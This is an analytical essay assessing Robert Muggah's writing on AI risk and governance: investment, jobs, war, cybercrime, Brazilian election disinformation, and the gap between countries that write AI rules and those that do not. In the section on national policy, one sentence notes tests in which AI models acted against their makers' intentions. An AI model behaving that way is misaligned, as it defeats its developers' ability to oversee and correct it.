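At the end of 2026, doubts about what AI can do look badly out of date. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a company securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. Muggah had also expected a shortage of data to push developers towards smaller, specialised models, but the strongest models are still general ones.

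It is less clear whether investors will get their money back. Muggah wrote that technology giants had spent about $750 billion on AI in 2025. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects of all kinds that year, according to Tom's Hardware, so his figure is either too high or covers many more companies. The same four planned to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in November. Its annualised revenue of about $50 billion had barely changed in two months, Fortune reported in December. A bubble means that investors have paid too much, which can happen even when the technology works.

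Muggah considers a pause in development unlikely because companies and governments fear falling behind. The AI Futures Project, whose "AI 2027" scenario he cites, has since called for one. In July 2026 its researchers proposed slowing AI research enough to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In November they forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Muggah had given a range for AGI from the late 2020s to mid-century.

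Muggah also sees energy as a constraint. He writes that electricity use by data centres will quadruple by 2030, but the International Energy Agency, the original source of the forecast, expected use to quadruple at data centres built for AI and to double across all data centres. He is right that better chips are unlikely to cancel out the growth.

The bulletin connects to Muggah's older work through its claim that AI creates systemic risk. He warns that one exploit or error could spread across a country's infrastructure "in minutes" once the same few models run in banks, power grids and weapons. This is plausible because organisations that use the same model share its flaws, but he offers little evidence that it has happened. For his examples from energy and finance, he links to a glossary entry on flash crashes and a news story about automated traders that learned to collude in a simulation.

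### Skilled jobs

In *AI is automating our jobs*, an essay for The Conversation from April 2025, Muggah and Bruno Giussani argue that AI threatens office workers as well as factory workers. Earlier machines mostly took over routine tasks, and people moved to work that needed skill or judgement. Muggah and Giussani think this option is disappearing because AI increasingly does skilled work too, such as fraud detection, contract review, medical image analysis and programming.

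They expect the effects to differ by region. Rich countries have many professional and clerical jobs that AI could do, but also more money to help people change jobs. India and the Philippines may lose outsourced jobs. In much of Africa, low wages and poor infrastructure give employers less reason to automate, which protects workers for now.

Most of the essay's job figures measure exposure, meaning that AI could do some of a job's tasks. Goldman Sachs, for instance, estimated that AI could significantly affect up to 300 million jobs. Workers in exposed jobs may lose them, or may keep them and work faster. The essay also cites 95,000 layoffs at American technology companies in 2024, many of which probably resulted more from over-hiring during the pandemic than from AI.

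In the later bulletin, Muggah puts the number of jobs disrupted by 2030 at close to 100 million. He links to an article on a World Economic Forum estimate of 92 million lost jobs. The Forum's researchers counted losses from every cause, including ageing populations and the green transition. They also expected 170 million new jobs over the same period, which Muggah does not mention.

In a 2026 study, Paweł Gmyrek and two colleagues conclude that AI will change more jobs than it eliminates. They agree with Muggah that richer countries are more exposed to AI (Campus Technology, *AI Will Reshape Work More than Replace It*, 2026). They add that women hold a larger share of exposed jobs, especially in clerical work, and that poorer countries could fall further behind if they cannot use AI.

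Call centres are a useful test because Muggah and Giussani single them out. Global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its 2023 peak by October 2026, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026). Yet the Philippine industry association says its member firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, The Straits Times reported. So far the decline is slow, and it is uneven even among the countries that Muggah and Giussani thought most vulnerable.

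### War and cyberattacks

Muggah has written little on AI in war. One paragraph of the bulletin covers it, with no sources. He writes that drones were "inching toward" full autonomy, and that rival automated systems could escalate a conflict before people understood what was happening. He is especially worried about AI in nuclear command and early warning.

The first part has already come true. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) recounts how, on 6 July 2026, Russian drones that their operators could no longer control attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians nearby. Moffett calls it the first reported case of its kind. Nuclear escalation is different because governments can keep humans in charge of the decision to fire, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that they should. That safeguard is weaker if the people who decide have only minutes and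 depend on a machine-generated account of what is happening.

He has worked longer on cyberattacks. In 2019, Muggah and Goodman described "a techno-war against city governments" in *Cities are easy prey for cybercriminals. Here's how they can fight back*. Their examples were ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. One closed Atlanta's city hall for five days in 2018, and others hit Baltimore's servers and emergency call centre. The attacks were serious, but "war" is the wrong word for them. American prosecutors charged two Iranian men over the Atlanta attack and described a scheme to make money, not an operation by the Iranian state.

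By 2025 Muggah thought AI would turn cybercrime into an industry. He cites an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on a link in a personalised email written by AI, the same rate as for emails by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary spam. Only about 100 people took part, and a click is only the first step in a theft. The wider trend has been what he expected. AI has made cyber operations faster and more autonomous, according to the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series*, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. But CyberScoop reported in November that the centre had also said the methods were not new and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. For most cities, updating software and keeping backups is therefore still the useful response.

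### Disinformation and elections

Muggah's work on elections is mostly about Brazil and mostly predates generative AI. Before the local elections of November 2020, Muggah, Hurel and Francisco warned in *Misinformation Is Threatening Brazil’s Elections, Too* of a "tidal wave" of deceptive material. According to a companion essay on openDemocracy, fact-checkers looked at 44,052 Facebook posts about the elections from one week in October and judged 4,675 of them false. More than half of the false posts attacked Guilherme Boulos, a left-wing candidate for mayor of São Paulo.

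These figures measure how much false material there was, but not whether it changed any votes. Boulos finished ahead of Celso Russomanno, whose campaign had spread a false video about Boulos. In Rio, Eduardo Paes won even though he was the target of some 3,400 defamatory posts with 4.2 million views.

The Igarapé Institute returned to the subject in *The Growing Threat of Disinformation and Misinformation in Latin America* (2023), which argues that AI will make convincing fakes cheap enough to sell as a service, and that platforms check Portuguese posts less carefully than English ones. It cites a test by Global Witness, a campaign group, which submitted ten advertisements with false election claims to Facebook's owner before Brazil's 2022 election. The company approved all ten, and approved four of them again when the group repeated the test. The paper also cites a January 2023 poll in which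 nearly 40% of Brazilians believed that Jair Bolsonaro, the defeated president, had won. That month his supporters stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court.

Experimental evidence suggests that false posts affect most people less than this implies. *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* describes an experiment that reduced people's exposure to possible misinformation on WhatsApp in the weeks before the 2022 vote. The participants remembered fewer false rumours, but they were not significantly less polarised or better at telling true from false. However, a few weeks may be too short to undo years of exposure, and we can learn little from an average about the small minority who turned to violence.

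The institute praises Brazil's courts for acting forcefully against false claims. But a judge who can order posts removed can also remove legitimate criticism. Salzburg Global notes public concern about censorship and doubts that any authority could reliably enforce Brazil's ban on election deepfakes in the 2026 campaign.

### AI in the Global Risks Report

The experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the second most severe risk of the next two years. They ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th over two years but fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. The rankings are based on how severe the experts, answering in 2025, rated each of 33 risks on a scale from one to seven, and do not estimate how likely each risk is. AI's low two-year rank partly reflects the choice of categories, since someone worried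 about AI-written propaganda or AI-assisted hacking could record that under misinformation or cyber insecurity, which came sixth.

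## Who should write the rules for AI

Muggah's main argument about AI policy is that rich countries and their companies write most of the rules, and that this will hurt poorer countries. He has usually made this argument with Gabriella Seiler and Gordon LaForge. LaForge is a policy analyst at New America, an American think tank. Seiler advises Igarapé and is a partner and director at Kunumi, a Brazilian AI company, according to her Project Syndicate author page. Kunumi could gain from the support for local AI companies that all three recommend.

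### The AI governance divide

In March 2023, Muggah, Seiler and LaForge warned in *AI and the Global South* that developing countries were adopting predictive software before they had rules for it. (Igarapé uses "Global South" to mean the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania.) They understood why governments short of money would want such tools, for instance to improve food security. But software can also discriminate, and they gave the example of an American program that wrongly rated Black defendants as far more likely than white ones to reoffend. The debate about safeguards was mostly in North America and Western Europe, and Muggah and his colleagues thought that technology made for rich markets is often a bad fit for poorer ones.

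They extended the argument in a 2024 brief for T20 Brasil, the network of think tanks that advised the G20 group of large economies during Brazil's presidency. They use the term "AI governance divide" for the gap in power and capacity between the countries that set rules for AI and those that do not. They argue that rules written in rich countries will favour those countries' interests, and that the resulting harm will cross borders.

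The claim about who writes the rules is well supported. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reached the same conclusion in *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable artificial intelligence*. Muggah and his co-authors link the power to write the rules to control of the technology. Of 109 notable models in a Stanford University index, 61 came from the United States, 25 from Western Europe, 15 from China and two from Egypt.

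They give fewer examples of rules that fit badly. One is about Kenyan workers who label data for training AI, some of whom have had to look at disturbing material. Few AI policies protect them, although companies in rich countries depend on their work. The example is a good one because a rule-writer in Brussels or Washington could easily miss this gap. The authors weaken it by adding that labelling could employ more than a billion people, which would be over a quarter of the world's workers.

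Another example is a Kenyan bill that would have made companies buy a costly licence before releasing an AI model. Large American AI companies, which can afford licences more easily than start-ups can, had promoted the idea. Kenyan start-ups protested against the bill. But the brief contains no evidence that the bill's drafters copied the idea from America, and a country can also write bad rules on its own.

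The argument is weakest on how harm crosses borders. The three authors expect lost jobs, state abuses and inequality to cause conflict and migration that spread to other countries. This applies Muggah's idea of systemic risk to regulation and, as with his account of food prices, there is little evidence for the later steps. The authors' notes for the Global Task Force on Predictive Analytics describe a more direct route, in which companies take advantage of countries with little oversight.

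### The Global Task Force on Predictive Analytics

Igarapé and New America set up the task force in 2023 to agree on principles for predictive software in developing countries, especially in public safety and development. Its 15 members included the Nobel laureate who runs the Philippine news site Rappler, a former head of machine-learning ethics at Twitter, and the OECD's director for science and technology. The group held three rounds of discussion that year, under a rule against quoting anyone by name without permission.

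The task force had no official authority, and it was less representative of the Global South than its purpose suggests. The Igarapé Institute's list of task force members includes five posts at organisations in developing countries and six at organisations in the United States or Canada, although some members who work in rich countries come from poorer ones.

In their collected background notes, *Global Task Force on Predictive Analytics for Security and Sustainable Development*, Muggah, Seiler and LaForge (2024) admit that they relied on studies from North America and Western Europe. They found little research on how predictive systems had performed in the Global South. Their principles are sensible (software should be fair, understandable and open to challenge), but differ little from the Western guidelines that Muggah and his colleagues consider inadequate.

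### What they want governments to do

The most practical advice in the notes for national governments is about buying software, because a government can change its purchasing rules even if its parliament cannot agree on an AI law. Officials often cannot judge what a vendor is selling, so the notes recommend that governments state minimum ethical standards when they invite bids and reject any product that falls short. The notes also recommend impact assessments before a purchase, testing afterwards, and randomised trials for crime forecasts. Igarapé planned such trials for its own tool but apparently never ran them.

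Neaher, Laforge and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible and Safe AI*, a guide for policymakers that Muggah and Seiler helped to write, cover national policy more broadly. They advise a government to decide what problem it wants to solve, put someone in charge, ask a group of experts for a draft, consult companies and others, and revise the policy as the technology changes. They also list measures to choose from:

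- giving government auditors access to data and algorithms
- deciding who is liable for particular harms
- limiting facial recognition
- protecting workers in the AI industry
- collecting local data, so that systems work for local people
- setting up "sandboxes", where companies can test products under supervision and with lighter rules

The guide does not rank these measures or estimate their cost, which a small ministry would need to know first. One of its judgements is also out of date. In April 2024 Neaher and colleagues called the danger of AI systems acting against their makers' intentions "largely hypothetical", but by October 2025 Muggah was citing tests in which models had done so.

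The brief to the G20 asks the group to agree on a statement of goals that includes the priorities of its poorer members, and to have digital ministers meet, as finance ministers did after the 2008 crash. Its third and most ambitious proposal is an Equitable AI Development Forum, through which countries would share data, computing power and researchers. The brief compares the forum to Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. The forum would do more than a statement to change who has influence, because countries that can build AI are harder to ignore.

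The authors hoped that Brazil and then South Africa would use their G20 presidencies to promote these ideas. But the United States boycotted South Africa's summit in November 2025 and held the presidency in 2026. The idea of shared computing reappeared at a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, where participants proposed regional pools of the chips that run AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

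### Counting the rules

Muggah's main evidence for the divide comes from two counts of "AI policy instruments", meaning any formal measure meant to guide or regulate AI, from a binding law to a voluntary company pledge. Giulia Neaher wrote up the earlier count in the Igarapé Institute's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Efforts in the Global South* (2024), with contributions from Muggah and others. That count had reached 473 by December 2023. The institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025), by Sehajleen Kaur, Katherine Aguirre and Muggah, introduced the AI Governance Ecosystem Database and raised the total to 734.

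For both counts, researchers combined existing lists, such as those from the OECD and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, and added items from their own web searches. The totals depend heavily on what the researchers include. In their notes for the task force, Muggah and colleagues mention over 100 sets of standards in June 2023 and over 1,000 guidelines and commitments that September, without explaining the difference.

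The yearly figures show how incomplete the earlier count was.

| Year | New items in the 2024 publication | New items in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 116 | 118 |
| 2019 | 121 | 130 |
| 2020 | 77 | 79 |
| 2021 | 52 | 60 |
| 2022 | 24 | 101 |
| 2023 | 15 | 98 |
| 2024 | not covered | 77 |

Neaher described a gradual decline in new policies after 2019. She suggested that most interested countries might already have acted, or that the data might be missing some policies. The later count in the 2025 report shows that missing entries largely explain the decline. The two counts agree closely up to 2021, but the later one has more than four times as many items for 2022 and over six times as many for 2023. Kaur, Aguirre and Muggah point out that the later count's drop in 2024 may have the same cause.

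The regional pattern remained after the correction. Africa had about 2% of the items in the earlier count, and sub-Saharan Africa had 2% in the later one. Latin America had 5% or 6% in both. Europe and North America still had well over half.

Laws and binding agreements make up only about 3% of the items in the 2025 report (12 of each), and most of these were still proposals. The report found just three comprehensive AI laws in force by January 2025, in the European Union, China and Peru. Most of the EU law's duties did not yet apply, and Peru, whose law mainly promotes the use of AI, did not issue detailed regulations until September 2025.

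Counting documents cannot measure enforcement, because a law with fines and a company's list of principles each count as one. The United States has 131 documents, more than any other country, but no comprehensive federal AI law. One of the report's examples of a policy instrument is Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. To measure enforcement, researchers would have to find out how many inspectors a regulator employs, how many systems they have examined and what happened to companies that broke the rules.

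The method also leaves out some important rules. The OECD's list supplied 47% of the database, and the researchers took from it only policies with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title. A data-protection law could therefore be missing even if it restricts AI companies more than a national AI strategy does. The report's example search terms are all in English, which makes documents in Portuguese or Arabic easier to overlook.

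Some of the report's regional comparisons are less informative than they look. The Global South's share of new items rose from 20% (about 10 items) in 2017 to 38% (about 29) in 2024. But the report's definition of the Global South includes China and wealthy Singapore, which together have 51 of its 183 items. The report thus treats China both as one of the powers that dominate rule-making and as part of the group those powers leave behind.

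They also report that the number of items from sub-Saharan Africa grew by 300%, from 3 in 2015–2019 to 12 in 2020–2024. These counts are so small that if the researchers had missed one item from the earlier period, the true growth would be 200%. Europe and Central Asia grew by only 19% but added 26 items, so the gap between the two regions widened.

The report's table of income groups gives upper-middle-income countries three items in all, which must be wrong because China alone has 27. The report also finds that private companies issued 13% of the items in the Global North and 3% in the Global South, and suggests that some voices may be excluded in poorer countries. Part of this difference arises because the OECD's list, which omits private companies, supplied a larger share of the southern items, as the report acknowledges in an endnote.

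### One agency or many

Muggah wants international rules for AI but has been inconsistent about who should make them. In *When It Comes to Responsible and Safe AI, a Global Divide Is Emerging* (The Global Observatory, April 2024), he supported more global regulation, including a possible agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. These models are very different, because the IAEA inspects nuclear sites while the climate panel only reviews research. Four months later, he and his co-authors told the G20 that a single agency or treaty would be "both insufficient and politically impossible". They preferred a "regime complex", a loose collection of institutions and agreements with different tasks.

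In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Klein and Patrick (2024) write that three of OpenAI's founders proposed an agency like the IAEA in 2023, but that by 2024 many people expected overlapping institutions instead.

Who should write the rules depends partly on what needs regulating. One agency could plausibly oversee the most powerful AI models, because companies train them in huge data centres that inspectors could find and visit. Finished models are harder to track than the scarce physical material that nuclear inspectors monitor, because anyone who has a model can copy it. The agency would be much less useful for checking a city's facial-recognition cameras or a hospital's diagnostic software, where police and health regulators already know the field.

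Small foreign ministries cannot send experts to dozens of network meetings the way rich countries can, a problem the G20 brief does not discuss. The network Muggah and his co-authors prefer could therefore widen the divide they want to close, unless someone pays for poorer countries to take part.

UN bodies avoid part of this problem because nearly every country already has a seat. A UN study of seven AI initiatives outside the UN found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of them. Kaur, Aguirre and Muggah overstate this finding when they write that these countries are not bound by any international AI policy instrument and have not put one forward. UNESCO's 193 member states had adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

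### Can poorer countries regulate too early?

The Kenyan start-ups' complaint applies more widely. If a country with a small AI industry imposes costs that only large foreign companies can bear, it may lose that industry and depend even more on those companies. Muggah and his co-authors reply that safety and innovation can go together, since people will reject a technology that harms them. This is reasonable, but they give no example of a developing country where regulation led to more use of AI.

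Their own view of the risk has also changed. In 2023 they invoked the precautionary principle, under which a government should not use powerful algorithms with unknown or disputed effects. In the G20 brief they argued that "missed use" may be a greater danger to developing countries than misuse, because people could go without better healthcare, schooling or farming advice. The two positions would lead a health ministry to opposite decisions about a promising but untested diagnostic tool.

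The conflict is easier to resolve if the rules depend on how AI is used. An app that advises farmers on when to plant can do some damage, but a farmer can ignore it, while someone misidentified by a police camera can't ignore the error. Strict rules for police and welfare agencies would also cost local start-ups less than a licence for every model, and would cover imported systems, which many poorer countries mostly use.

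If this objection is right and some countries are wise to wait, a low policy count in Igarapé's data is not always a sign of weakness. The divide is more worrying where a government wants to regulate but lacks the staff or bargaining power to do it.

### New laws and the UN

Several countries have passed AI laws since Igarapé's database closed in January 2025. Japan's 2025 law mainly promotes research and carries no penalties. Kazakhstan and Vietnam passed broad laws in late 2025, and South Korea's earlier law took effect in January 2026. Vietnam's law sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU's does, which fits Muggah's point that developing countries tend to borrow from rich ones. But a government that borrows a framework may still be free to choose its own priorities and penalties.

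Brazil has moved more slowly. Its main AI bill also follows the EU's approach, with added rights for individuals, and a senator proposed a looser version in December 2023 to encourage innovation. The Senate passed a bill in December 2024. In June 2026 the president of the lower house said its text was still being drafted and depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The vote was then delayed until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still in the lower house, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). Meanwhile, Brazil's electoral court had imposed strict rules on AI for the 2026 campaign, so the country had some binding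 rules on AI even without an AI law.

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence, so it resembles the climate panel more than the IAEA. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled to meet first in Geneva in July 2026, gives every country a place in the discussion. Neither body can make binding rules, but together they address part of Muggah's complaint by giving poorer countries access to the same evidence as rich ones and a forum where they can respond to it.

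António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries at the Barbados summit on 23 November 2026 to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. They could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the companies that build AI must also be accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres cannot compel anyone to act, and his term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the plan.

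The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have shown little interest in regulating AI. Trump and Xi Jinping ruled it out when they met in late September, according to Senado Notícias. That month Trump also brought together technology executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Muggah assumes that rich countries will write rules that suit themselves, but the home governments of the companies that make the most powerful models may write few rules at all. Developing countries could still set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, and would have more bargaining power if they did so together.
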